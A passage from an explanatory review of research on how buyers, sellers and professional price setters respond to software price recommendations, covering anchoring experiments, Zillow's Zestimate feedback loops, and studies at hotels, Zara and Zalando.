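The comparisons so far have been between seeing a software price and seeing no price. In many markets, people would otherwise see some other number, which may be worse. A used-car buyer, for example, normally starts from the seller's asking price.

Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, ran two online experiments with 390 participants in total. Each participant estimated a fair market price for six cars from a German online portal. For half of the cars, the researchers displayed an anchor, which was a high asking price, an advertisement for an unrelated product, or both. They also randomly assigned participants to receive an AI verdict on whether the asking price was fair, an explanation of how the car's features affected its value, or both.

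The verdict helped people estimate a fair price despite the anchors, with or without the explanation. The explanation alone helped when there was no asking price, but it did not reduce the effect of an asking price or an advertisement, so knowing which features matter was apparently not enough to overcome these anchors.

One reason may be that a verdict can tell people which way to adjust, while a list of features leaves them to work out the direction themselves. Telling people the direction reduced anchoring in the experiment by Simmons and colleagues. Haag and colleagues had suggested two other mechanisms before running the experiments. The verdict might prompt people to rethink, or people might rely on it fully and pay less attention to everything else.

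If people rely fully on the software's verdict, it has replaced one anchor with another. Suppose a car is worth $10,000, and a buyer who saw no prices would say $9,800. If she sees an asking price of $12,000 and moves halfway toward it, she says $10,900. If she instead moves halfway toward a software price of $10,200, she says $10,000. The software price gives her a much better estimate, but it influences her as strongly as the asking price did, since she moves half the distance in both cases. If the software had priced the car at $13,000, her estimate would have been worse than with the asking price.

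Displacement can therefore make individual estimates more accurate without making them independent. Sellers make different mistakes when they set asking prices, so buyers who anchor on those prices make different mistakes too. But if the software overvalues a car model, everyone who relies on it overvalues that model. This may suit a dealer who wants accurate valuations, but it is less suitable for one who wants employees to catch the software's mistakes, because their estimates will tend to agree with the software when it is wrong.

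The same reasoning affects what a firm should compare a software-first workflow with. A hotel manager who can't see the software's recommended price may still anchor on yesterday's price or on what competitors charge. If those numbers are less accurate than the software's, hiding the recommendation for good could make her prices worse. A human-first workflow avoids some of that loss because she sees the recommendation before she sets the final price.

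### Overriding a recommendation in a pricing game

People in these experiments estimated a value that already existed. A firm setting a price often has a different task, because the best price depends on what its competitors do. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied recommended prices in this kind of setting in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*.

The 300 participants, in laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, played firms in markets with two sellers. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5 in every round. Sixty simulated customers would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm, splitting evenly if the prices were equal. The firms had no costs. After each round there was a 95 percent chance that the same two firms would play another, and participants played five of these repeated games.

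A third of the participants set prices themselves. Another third could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game. The rest could choose to receive the algorithm's recommendations. These then appeared already filled in on the pricing screen, but participants could enter a different price in any round.

The algorithm had learned to collude by playing against other algorithms. It charged 4 as long as both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. If either firm deviated, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1, then returned to 4. Participants knew that using the algorithm could raise their profits.

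Between 45 and 86 percent of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. More people used it when they could override it, but use declined over time in both groups. Those who could override it repeatedly did so and undercut its prices. By the last game, average market prices were higher among participants without the algorithm than in either group that could use it.

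Participants can have a strategic reason to override the recommended price, so this doesn't show that people resist anchoring when money is at stake. If both firms charge the recommended 4, each sells to 30 customers and earns 120. A firm that charges 3 instead sells to all 60 and earns 180. The algorithm's punishment in the next round would have both firms charge 1 and earn only 30 each. Over two rounds, undercutting a rival who always follows the algorithm therefore earns 210, compared with 240 for following it. But a participant can't be sure that her rival will follow it. If she expects the rival to charge 3, she earns nothing by charging the recommended 4 and 120 by charging 2.

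A player in this game may therefore override the recommendation because she is guessing what a competitor will do, wants quick profit or dislikes the algorithm. She can do so without having a different opinion about what the product is worth, so a gap between her price and the recommendation isn't evidence that either is wrong, and the idea of an independent check doesn't carry over directly. There is also no true value to score her price against, and the best response to one rival may be a bad response to another.

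The game shows that people don't always keep a price just because it is already filled in. But changing it took very little effort, and nobody had to justify the change. Participants had also chosen to receive the recommendations, so they may have differed from people whose employer makes them use a pricing tool. Pricing in real markets usually involves both valuation and strategic guessing. A property manager has to judge what a renovated kitchen adds to the rent and guess whether the building across the street is about to offer a free month. If she rejects a recommended rent, the firm needs to know which of the two she disagreed with before it can learn anything from the difference between her rent and the recommended one.

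### How randomizing the displayed price would help

The cleanest way to measure how much a software price moves people's estimates is to show different prices for the same item to randomly chosen people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead showed the same price for a given apartment to everyone who saw a model, except on one apartment, so that they could isolate the effect of how the screen presented the model. Their design therefore can't yield an anchoring index for ordinary apartments.

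The Iowa data come closer, because participants who valued the same house could see different prices, depending on which model the researchers had assigned them to. Random noise in the six-fact model caused part of the difference. Guo and colleagues used the two models to study complementary information and don't report an anchoring index, but their design allows one. The best groups to compare are the two that saw only a price, since differences in the explanations can't affect them.

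These groups had 69 and 74 participants, or only three or four people per group for each of the 240 houses, so an analyst would have to pool the houses. The first estimates would help because they show whether the groups disagreed before they saw the software's price.

The analyst would also need the best weight to judge whether the estimates moved too far. The data include sale prices, so she can calculate it from the errors in people's first estimates and in the software's prices. An index above the best weight would be consistent with anchoring, but people might also have overrated the software.

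Even then, the result would apply only to people who had already given a first estimate. To learn how strongly the software's price influences estimates in a software-first workflow, a researcher would also need groups who see one of the two prices before estimating.

### What online participants can't show about professionals

The participants in the valuation experiments were mostly members of the public reading short tables of facts on a screen. In the Iowa experiment they spent a little over 20 minutes on 24 estimates, or less than a minute each. The New York workers received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, so accuracy earned them nothing extra. Guo and colleagues paid a bonus of up to $3 for accuracy, but reducing the error on every estimate from $50,000 to $40,000 would have added only about 30 cents. People with so little at stake may well accept a plausible number to save effort.

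The participants also had little to contribute, because people in online experiments typically have the same facts as the software or fewer. A property manager can walk through an apartment and notice the smell of damp. Some researchers have tried to give participants a similar advantage. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes a house-price task in which participants see three facts that the model lacks. They see the model's price before giving their own estimate, as on a typical pricing screen.

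Better information should make professionals rely on the software less, but other parts of their work could make them rely on it more. A manager who sets hundreds of prices a week has more reason to save effort than someone who values twelve houses once, and a manager who has to justify rejecting the software's prices to a boss may accept one she doubts. Over years of using the same tool, she could learn where it tends to fail, or her own judgment could come to match its prices, as the New York pilot suggests.

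Listing prices influenced the real estate agents in Northcraft and Neale's study, so expertise alone is unlikely to remove the effect. But the 57 to 69 percent from Iowa depends on how much the participants knew, what they stood to gain and how good the software was. All three are different in a landlord's office, so a firm shouldn't use that figure to predict how far software prices will move its own managers' estimates.

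## Do published home valuations move what sellers ask and buyers pay?

People selling a house have far more at stake than online participants, and they know the house far better. They can also look up a software price for it. Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimates of market value, called Zestimates, for more than 104 million homes. According to Zillow, the inputs include tax assessments, earlier sales and the prices of comparable homes. On the page of a home for sale, the Zestimate appears just below the seller's asking price, so buyers see it too, whereas tenants don't see the recommended rent on a property manager's screen.

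List prices tend to be close to Zestimates, but this may only be because both reflect the same bedrooms, street and recent sales. Comparing the two can also understate the Zestimate's influence. An owner whose new kitchen isn't in the public records will ask for much more than the Zestimate, even if it influenced her. Researchers therefore look for changes in the Zestimate that are unrelated to a home's value.

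Yu (2020) studied 120,482 sales around Philadelphia and found that sale prices respond to outside shocks to the Zestimate. But researchers have often had trouble finding out which estimates buyers and sellers saw at the time. Zillow's pages include a graph of past Zestimates, which the company calculates by running old data through its newest algorithm, so the graph can differ a lot from the numbers they saw.

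### Three algorithm updates

Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, avoided this problem by copying the Zestimates displayed on the pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They did this roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample is the 38,491 homes that owners put up for sale.

Zillow updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, which abruptly changed the Zestimates of most homes. Fu and colleagues worked out how each update changed the value the algorithm assigned to recorded facts about a home, such as its floor area, age and type of parking. They then tested whether list prices moved with that part of the Zestimate. Suppose an update adds 3 percent to the Zestimates of homes with a garage and nothing to the rest. If list prices for homes with garages immediately rise 2 percent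 relative to those of similar homes without garages, the Zestimate is the likely reason.

This reasoning assumes that people's own opinion of garages did not change when the software was updated. Seasons could violate that assumption, since buyers may care more about a patio in April than in February. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only homes listed within about a month of an update, because tastes should change more gradually than software.

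A 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the list price by 0.733 percent across all homes listed in 2019, and by 0.579 percent among those listed close to the updates. The lower figure may well be the better one, because the assumption is more believable close to the updates. *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), an earlier version of the research, estimated 0.66 percent using variation in the Zestimate that came from comparable homes in other neighborhoods. Zillow rarely displayed those homes, and sellers and their agents had probably never looked at them. With all three estimates between 0.58 and 0.73 percent, it is fairly safe to say that sellers respond strongly.

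The effect on sale prices is smaller and much less certain. Texas doesn't make sellers disclose sale prices, so this analysis covers only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh. With the list price held fixed, a 1 percent higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081 percent. Without the June update, the estimate falls to 0.054 percent and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It rises to 0.181 percent when the analysis allows up to five days, instead of three, between the listing and the recorded Zestimate. The estimate in the 2022 version was 0.26 percent. These estimates are all positive, but they vary too much to rely on any one of them.

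### A 10 percent error

Suppose that without a Zestimate, a seller would list her house at $400,000 and sell it for that price. The Zestimate is $440,000, which is 10 percent too high. At a pass-through of 0.733, she lists the house at about $429,000, and at 0.579, about $423,000. This assumes sellers respond to a mistake as they did to the updates, which is reasonable if they can't tell the two apart. If the Zestimate is still 10 percent too high when buyers see it, they pay about 0.8 percent more at any given list price, or roughly $3,000.

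The $3,000 leaves out any extra that buyers pay because the seller asked for more. In Fu and colleagues' data, a 1 percent higher list price goes with a 0.94 percent higher sale price. If the list price caused all of that, the total effect of the error would be about $30,000. That is surely too high, because better houses both list and sell for more. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, also used algorithm updates and estimated that an extra $10,000 on the Zestimate adds $1,500 to the sale price. In this example that would be $6,000, so most of the error would not reach the sale price.

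The gap between 0.733 and 0.081 comes partly from what the researchers held fixed. The 0.733 is the list price's whole response, while the 0.081 is only the part of the buyers' response that remains once the list price is given. By then the Zestimate already reflects the list price, so it gives buyers little further information.

But sellers also have more freedom to set the wrong price. An owner who asks too much can cut the price later, though this delays the sale. To complete a sale, she needs a buyer who has compared the house with others and will spend his own money on it. An inspection and an appraisal often follow before the sale closes.

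### How the list price gets into the Zestimate

Once an owner lists her house, Zillow feeds the list price into its algorithm. In the 2022 analysis, a 1 percent higher list price was associated with a 0.72 percent higher Zestimate after listing, while a 1 percent higher earlier Zestimate was associated with an increase of only 0.25 percent. If those correlations describe the algorithm, the new Zestimate in the example would be about $431,000, close to the seller's $429,000 asking price. The seller and a buyer would both see two numbers that seem to support each other, although both are too high because of the same original error.

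Zillow reports a median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 7.0 percent for other homes. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, by the real estate agent Firks, gives similar figures for August 2026, 1.78 and 7.20 percent. The on-market figure greatly overstates how well the software can value a house independently, because the algorithm uses the list price, which already reflects what the seller knows about the house, such as a new kitchen. A program that only repeated the list price would also look accurate, because homes usually sell for close to it. Firks points out that a house is off the market until its owner lists it. An owner deciding what to ask should therefore expect an error of about 7 percent.

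Using the list price also biases the Zestimate upward. In the 2022 data, Zestimates were on average below the eventual sale price before a home was listed and above it afterwards. Sellers typically ask for more than they get, and some of that excess seems to carry over into the Zestimate.

### Do the errors build up or fade?

Zillow can check its Zestimates only against sale prices, and the Zestimates may have influenced those. Malik and Manzoor built a mathematical model of what could follow. In a simplified form, ignoring random variation,

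sale price = (1 − reliance) × true value + reliance × software price

where the true value is what the house would fetch if nobody saw a software price. The error that the company measures is the gap between the software price and the sale price, which equals (1 − reliance) × true error. The table applies this to a house worth $400,000 that the software values at $440,000. The true error is $40,000 in every row.

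| Reliance on the software | Sale price | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 15% | $406,000 | $34,000 |
| 50% | $420,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $440,000 | $0 |

In the model, people rely on the software more when the company reports smaller errors. Greater reliance makes the measured errors smaller, which encourages still more reliance. This process can always settle at complete reliance, and it must do so if the software starts out accurate enough relative to people's own valuations. Under complete reliance, every house sells for the software's price, so the software appears perfect even though sale prices may have nothing to do with what buyers would otherwise have wanted to pay.

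Malik and Manzoor offer one piece of suggestive evidence that Zestimates were overconfident. Zillow displays a range of likely sale prices with each Zestimate. When it updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 percent, but the average width of the range grew from 22.7 to 24.7 percent. More accurate software should allow a narrower range, so the old ranges may have been too narrow. But Zillow could have had other reasons to widen them, and Malik and Manzoor say that the change doesn't confirm their model.

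Fu and colleagues found a more reassuring result in a simulated market of 10,000 similar homes. When they raised the Zestimates by an average of 20 percent, list and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Each step in the loop passed on only part of the error, and averaging across many comparable homes canceled out errors on individual homes.

The simulation probably makes errors fade too quickly, because it calculates sale prices from the Zestimate and leaves out the list price. In the simulation, if the Zestimates of unlisted homes are 10 percent too high, list prices rise by about 7 percent and sale prices by about 1 percent. The next Zestimates, which average list and sale prices, are about 4 percent too high. If sale prices also followed list prices as closely as the raw correlation suggests, the next Zestimates would be between 7 and 8 percent too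 high, so the error would still fade, but much more slowly.

To test this with real prices, the researchers looked at homes that were already for sale when the American government declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020. Relative to their list prices, these homes sold for more than expected in some zip codes and for less in others. If the loop locked in such shocks, later prices in the two groups of zip codes should have stayed apart. Among homes listed from May to August, list prices were 4 to 5 percent higher in the zip codes where the earlier homes had sold for more than expected. The gap then fell to between 2 and 3 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that shocks fade, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting gap of several percent. Prices might also have converged for reasons unrelated to the Zestimate.

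These findings conflict less than they seem to. Malik and Manzoor agree that a mistake about one house gradually fades, and their model doesn't produce price bubbles. Instead, the company's reported confidence and people's reliance on it build up. Fu and colleagues fix reliance at the level they measured, so this buildup can't happen in their simulation. Malik and Manzoor assume that people believe the reported accuracy and that the company never corrects it. They expect the problem to shrink but not disappear if people understand the feedback loop.

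Some evidence suggests that people don't simply believe the reported accuracy. In the 2022 study, buyers and sellers responded less to a Zestimate when the Zestimates of comparable homes nearby had been far from list or sale prices. Zillow tends to hide a Zestimate that is far from the list price, which limits the spread of large errors but also hides disagreements that could have warned a buyer. Researchers would have to track reliance over many years to test Malik and Manzoor's prediction that it gradually rises, and Fu and colleagues had only two years of data.

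### Who gains from a published estimate?

Zestimates might help people overall even if they spread some errors. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, by Runshan Fu and four coauthors in the journal Marketing Science, finds that both buyers and sellers gain from them on average. The researchers built a structural model of how buyers and sellers make decisions, fitted it to real sales and used it to calculate what would have happened without the Zestimate.

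In their account, the gains come mainly from reduced uncertainty. Suppose a seller has no idea what her house is worth and takes the first offer, $385,000, from a buyer who would have paid up to $390,000. With a better idea of its value, she might wait for a buyer who would pay up to $430,000 and sell to him for $405,000. She would get $20,000 more, minus the cost of waiting. The second buyer's surplus, the most he would pay minus the price, would be $25,000, compared with $5,000 for the first buyer. Both sides can gain because the house goes to someone who wants it more.

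The paper's abstract gives no percentages. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that the Zestimate raised buyer surplus by 5.94 percent and seller profit by 4.36 percent on average, based on 4,027 properties in Pittsburgh. The buyer average needs some caution because it is lower than the release's figures for both low-income neighborhoods (9.09 percent) and wealthy ones (7.26 percent), which is possible only if the average includes other neighborhoods or uses a different calculation. The seller average falls between the two neighborhood figures of 4.78 and 4.21 percent.

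These gains are averages, and many people didn't benefit. According to INFORMS, seller profit rose for only 44 percent of the homes that the Zestimate undervalued, so more than half of those sellers gained nothing or lost money. Buyer surplus rose for 73 percent of the homes that it overvalued.

### Learning, anchoring or bargaining?

A pass-through of 0.58 or 0.73 could reflect either strong anchoring or sensible learning. Malik and Manzoor cite surveys from before pricing algorithms that put errors in people's home valuations at 5.3, 14 and 16 percent. If these errors are comparable with Zillow's 7 percent and independent of Zillow's errors, they give a rough guide to the best weight on the Zestimate, which is 0.36 for an owner whose typical error is 5.3 percent, 0.80 for one at 14 percent and 0.84 for one at 16 percent. The measured responses would then be too strong for a well-informed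 seller with a good agent but, if anything, a little weak for an owner who is mostly guessing.

Sellers also responded more where other information was scarce, as would be expected if they were learning from the valuations. In the 2022 data, pass-through to list prices was 0.74 in Austin, where many sale prices are secret, and 0.65 in the other two cities. Within Boston and Pittsburgh, pass-through was higher in neighborhoods with a wide mix of homes, which are harder to compare. But insufficient adjustment from an anchor could cause the same pattern, because people who know less find a wider range of values plausible.

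Fu and colleagues found a result that is harder to explain as learning. They compared homes whose Zestimate was just above the list price (by at most 0.1 percent) with homes whose Zestimate was just below it (by at most 1 percent). Homes in the first group found a buyer in about a sixth less time. The difference in Zestimates was smaller than the software's typical error, so it should hardly have mattered to a careful buyer. Buyers may have been reacting to what looked like a bargain. This isn't clear evidence of anchoring either, because the two groups' sale prices did not differ detectably.

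Sellers also responded unevenly, giving the least weight to Zestimates more than 20 percent below the prices of comparable homes nearby and more weight to those more than 20 percent above. Wishful thinking and bargaining both predict a preference for high numbers, but neither learning nor anchoring does by itself. A seller who knows that buyers will see a Zestimate of $440,000 can make an asking price of $429,000 look like a discount, even if she thinks the house is worth $400,000. A property manager can't use a recommended rent this way because her tenants never see it, so the pass-through from Zestimates may overstate how strongly she would respond.

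Learning probably explains much of the average response of list prices, and could explain all of it. Some anchoring is also likely, given Northcraft and Neale's results with real estate agents. But we can't tell from these studies how much anchoring contributes, because nobody recorded what the sellers would have asked before they looked at the Zestimate.

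## What do professional price setters do with the software's price?

People who price hotel rooms or clothes for a living can set hundreds of prices in a week, while a homeowner may set one asking price in ten years. These professionals know their products and see how earlier prices turned out, but they have little time for each price.

How price setters use a recommended price depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. At the hotels described below, the old price stays until a manager changes it. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, the software's price takes effect unless someone overrides it. A manager too hurried to act will therefore ignore the software's price at the hotels and accept it at Zalando. The fashion chain Zara is in between, because its managers decide every week whether to mark down each category of clothes.

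### One click or several screens

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023; final version published in *Management Science*, January 2026) studies nine European hotels, eight of them at resorts. The hotels are family-run and have about 50 rooms each, so managers spend only a small part of their week on pricing. All nine pay a fixed fee to the same revenue management company, whose software uses bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices to recommend a price for every combination of room and arrival date. The data contain almost 6 million daily observations over about 14 months.

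A manager who logs in sees each room's current price and its recommended price. She can accept a whole set of recommendations with one click, but to enter different prices, she has to open another screen and type each one. If she doesn't log in, the current prices stay in place.

The software changed its recommendations about once a week, and managers changed a given price about once a month. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly in 84 percent of cases, and in 95 percent of cases where it differed from the current price by more than 10 percent. When they typed in a price by hand, it moved on average only 72 percent of the way from the current price to the recommendation. If a room costs €100 and the software recommends €110, the average typed price would be about €107.

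These figures come from the cases in which the price started out equal to the recommendation, about a third of the data. Garcia and colleagues chose them so that a gap between the two would reflect new information instead of an old disagreement. This choice is sensible, but it excludes many cases in which managers had already set a different price. Across all the data, managers copied the recommendation 66.5 percent of the time, and pass-through for manual edits was 0.54. The researchers attribute the lower pass-through to measurement error from those earlier disagreements.

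### Signs that changing a price is costly

Some of the evidence on adjustment costs comes from an earlier article on the same hotels, *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (2022). Managers' price changes followed their working week, while the software's recommendations did not. One hotel made 47 percent of its changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. Another made two thirds of its changes on Tuesdays and Fridays. Demand for rooms doesn't follow that schedule, so the managers were probably changing prices when they had time.

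Managers also changed far more prices on days when they copied recommendations for at least a full week of arrivals. This suggests copying takes less time per price, though managers may also copy in bulk because many prices need changing that day.

The sizes of the price changes help to distinguish adjustment costs from anchoring on the old price. Anchoring should produce many small changes, because someone anchored on €100 tends to move only a little way from it. Adjustment costs should produce larger changes, because someone who finds any change a nuisance waits until a large one seems worthwhile. Very small changes were rare at the hotels, and the average change was about 5 percent, so adjustment costs explain the long periods without a price change better than anchoring does.

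### Why managers copy the largest changes most often

Managers are less careful when the software recommends a drastic change than when it recommends a small one. Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which a manager decides in two steps. She first decides whether to look at a price at all. If she does, some relevant facts come to mind, and she then either copies the recommendation or spends more time and thought working out her own price.

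Suppose a price 1 percent away from the best one costs the hotel €1, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so a 3 percent error costs €9 and a 10 percent error costs €100. Looking at the price takes €25 worth of the manager's time, and working out her own takes another €60. If the software recommends a 3 percent change, following it would save only about €9, so she leaves the old price alone. If it recommends a 10 percent change, following it would save about €100, so she looks at the price.

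Usually the price setter sees nothing wrong with the software's price. More thought would recover perhaps €25 but cost €60, so she copies the price. But suppose she remembers that the hotel's chef is on leave and thinks this makes the recommendation 8 percent too high. Copying would now cost another €64, or €89 in total, so she edits the price by hand.

On a quiet day, a manager looks even at small recommended changes and has time to edit them. On a busy day, when her time is worth more, she looks only at large ones and has little time to do more than accept them. She is therefore more likely to be busy when she looks at a large change than when she looks at a small one, which raises the share of large changes that she copies. Garcia and colleagues estimate that working out a price by hand costs managers about ten times as much as looking at the recommendation and copying it.

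### Why a vendor might exaggerate

The software company also wants the hotel to earn more, because it advertises its clients' revenue gains. But it doesn't pay for the manager's time, so it wants her to change prices more often than she wants to.

In the example above, suppose the best change is 4 percent. If the software shows 4 percent, the manager expects to save €16, so she ignores the recommendation. If it shows 6 percent instead, she expects to save €36, so she looks at the recommendation and copies it. The price is now off by 2 percent, which costs the hotel €4 instead of €16. The vendor can advertise the €12 improvement in the hotel's pricing, but the manager has spent €25 of her time on it.

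Managers who understand this will adjust for it. If they expect the software to multiply every change by 1.2, they will read 12 percent as 10. The vendor still can't gain by dropping the exaggeration while managers expect it, because they would read an unexaggerated 10 percent as about 8 and act less often. The exaggeration also makes copied prices slightly wrong, because a manager who thinks 10 percent is right will still copy 12 if correcting it takes more than €4 of her time.

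The factor of 1.2 is the researchers' estimate for the nine hotels together. Their separate estimates for each hotel imply factors from about 1.1 to 1.7. If discounting were the only reason for a pass-through of 0.72, the factor would be 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4. Garcia and colleagues' figure is lower because managers mostly edit by hand when they disagree with the software, as in the case of the absent chef. If the software exaggerates, a manager whose own information supports a large change can often just copy the software's price, so those who edit by hand tend to have reasons for a smaller change. This pushes pass-through below what discounting alone would produce.

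Nobody has observed the exaggeration directly. The researchers had no access to the algorithm and no outside measure of the best price, so they inferred the factor from how managers responded. They got similar values when they dropped the assumption that the vendor exaggerates by the amount that suits it best, but this check also relies on managers' responses. Software that overreacts to a handful of bookings could produce the same data without any strategy, as could managers who anchor on the current price and raise it from €100 to only €107 instead of €110.

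The theory is still a useful warning about how to judge reviewers. If the software recommends price changes that are too large, a manager who follows them only partway may be correcting its error, and training her to follow them more closely would make the firm's prices worse.

### What the hotels might gain from full delegation

Garcia and colleagues used their model to estimate what would happen if the software set prices without the manager. Their baseline was a hotel that never changes its prices. If such a hotel lost €10,000 a year because its prices were wrong, managers working with the software would reduce that loss to between €9,700 and €9,900, depending on the hotel. The software alone would reduce it to between €6,400 and €9,600, a reduction of 4 to 36 percent. About 80 percent of the benefit would come from changing prices more often. The rest would be split equally between ending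 the exaggeration and processing information without using the manager's time.

These gains depend on how much of the variation in the best price the software can predict. At the hotel with the most to gain, the estimated standard deviation is 3.2 percent for the part the software can predict, and 2.6 and 3.5 percent for the two parts only the manager can learn. The variances are 10.2, 6.8 and 12.3, so the software's share is 10.2 ÷ 29.3, or about 35 percent. This equals the estimated gain from delegation, apart from rounding, because software that sets prices alone removes exactly the part of the error it can predict.

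The managers could therefore have found out more than the software knew, even at this hotel. At three others, the researchers think delegating pricing to the software would give up a lot of money because most of the relevant information is local. But the managers' knowledge rarely affected the price. Delegation looks good in this comparison because the existing review accomplishes so little, and the researchers also show that a well-informed manager with low adjustment costs would do better than the software alone.

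No hotel tried delegation as part of the study. The percentages also don't measure how much money is involved, so a 36 percent cut in pricing losses could be worth very little to a hotel with small losses.

### An old rule of thumb at Zara

Zara's managers rejected the software's recommendations much more often. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven Zara clearance sales between 2010 and 2013, with more than 374,000 pricing decisions. Each sale lasts 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country sets the markdown price for each category, which is the set of items in a product group that share a price, such as all the women's basic shirts at €19.95. Prices can't go back up during the sale, and once two categories reach the same price, they have to stay together.

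Before Zara introduced the software, managers worked from a weekly report that showed how long the stock would last at the current rate of sales. They usually marked a category down if its stock would outlast the sale, or if they wanted to merge it with another and have one fewer price to set. The software instead looks for the prices that bring in the most revenue. It shows a recommended price and a revenue forecast alongside the figures from the old report, and recalculates the forecast if the manager enters a different price.

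The price that sells all the stock can differ from the price that brings in the most money. If a store could sell 60 of its last 100 shirts at €15 or all of them at €8, the higher price would earn €900 and the lower one €800. In a 2008 pilot at Zara, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Zara expected managers to follow the software's prices because their pay depended on the revenue they generated.

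Many Zara managers did not follow the software's recommended price. In the winter sale of 2010, managers of countries where Zara owns the stores set the recommended price 61 percent of the time, and managers of franchise countries did so 46.4 percent of the time. Both groups set a lower price than recommended more often than a higher one. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was about 20 percent.

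The managers' deviations resembled the old rule. Each additional week that the stock was going to last raised the chance of a deviation by about one percentage point in both groups. When managers deviated, they also tended to leave fewer separate categories than the software recommended, which was the other half of the old rule. Distrust of the forecasts for slow-selling clothes might explain the first pattern, but the second has little to do with forecasts.

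This only partly resembles anchoring on the old price. A manager who anchored on last week's price would mark it down too little, whereas Zara's managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged. They were attached to a pricing method that led them away from both the old price and the recommended one.

A heavier workload had opposite effects on how often the two groups deviated from the software's price. In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional category in a product group raised the chance of a deviation by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 39 percent, and made deviations about 23 percent larger. In franchise countries, each additional category lowered the chance by 1.5 points, from an average of 53.6 percent, though the evidence for this effect is weaker. The size of deviations in franchise countries didn't change detectably.

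Both responses could be ways of saving effort. A manager can merge categories so that she has fewer prices to set next week, or she can accept the software's prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers of Zara's own stores, who worked together at its Spanish headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves when the work got harder. Franchise managers had no such colleagues to compare themselves with. This explanation is a guess, but the opposite results are a good reason not to assume that busy people always defer to software.

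### A change to Zara's screen

Zara then tried to draw managers' attention away from unsold stock. In 2011, it began displaying their revenue so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no detectable effect. In 2012, it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, to give her a point of comparison. A manager at 43 percent, for example, could now see that she was behind the 47 percent she had reached a year earlier.

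Franchise managers' adherence, which was 46.4 percent in 2010, rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of the other managers after the second change. The screen still displayed the same kind of recommendation, and the change didn't make overriding it harder. If the change caused the increase, many of the earlier rejections probably came from managers pursuing the wrong goal.

That condition matters because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once. The comparison group also saw the new figures and had helped design them. Adherence rose most, by 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern would appear without a new screen, because unusually high or low figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call their results on the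 screen changes preliminary.

### Blocked overrides at Zalando

Zalando provides the only randomized evidence of the three, in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024) by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, three of whom worked for the company. Every week, Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount of up to 70 percent for each product in each country. Category managers see the resulting price and can override it only with a lower one, and they propose the same discount for every country. Other managers then approve or reject the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. Overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

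The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of overrides that the company forecast to be worst for profit margins. The researchers randomly blocked some of these overrides, leaving the algorithm's price in place. The category managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't adapt to it.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every kind of override. The table shows how blocking affected the products for which managers had proposed an override. For the second experiment, it includes only products whose override had been approved.

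| Overrides that the researchers blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half by forecast | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: worse half by forecast | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: better half by forecast | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Blocking a manager's override can reduce sales and still raise profit because it prevents a deep discount. Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €40, and a manager discounts it to €42 and sells 100, for a profit of €200. At the algorithm's price of €55, Zalando would sell only 35 but make a profit of €525.

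The 237 percent figure should still be read with caution. Without blocking, half of the products in the first experiment would have made a profit and the other half a loss, so the percentage is measured against a small net profit. In the second experiment, blocking the same kind of override raised profit by only 11 percent. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant effect to the smaller sample, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the margin of error rules out an effect near 237 percent. The evidence is stronger for the better half, where the forecast favored the managers' discounts and blocking them cost the company about a third of its profit on those products.

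Some managers may have improved these prices because they knew about fashion trends that the algorithm had missed. But the company's own forecasts identified the successful overrides in advance, so its software must already have had some of the relevant information. Huelden and colleagues suggest that safety limits explain the difference. To prevent drastic mistakes, Zalando limits how far the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next, and managers can go beyond those limits. A good override may therefore be a discount that the software's forecasts supported but its limits ruled out.

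The managers' worst overrides may have happened partly because they used the same discount in every country. If the algorithm sets a discount of 10 percent in one country and 40 percent in another, a manager who enters 40 percent for both gives away money in the first. In both experiments, blocking overrides increased the variation in discounts between countries.

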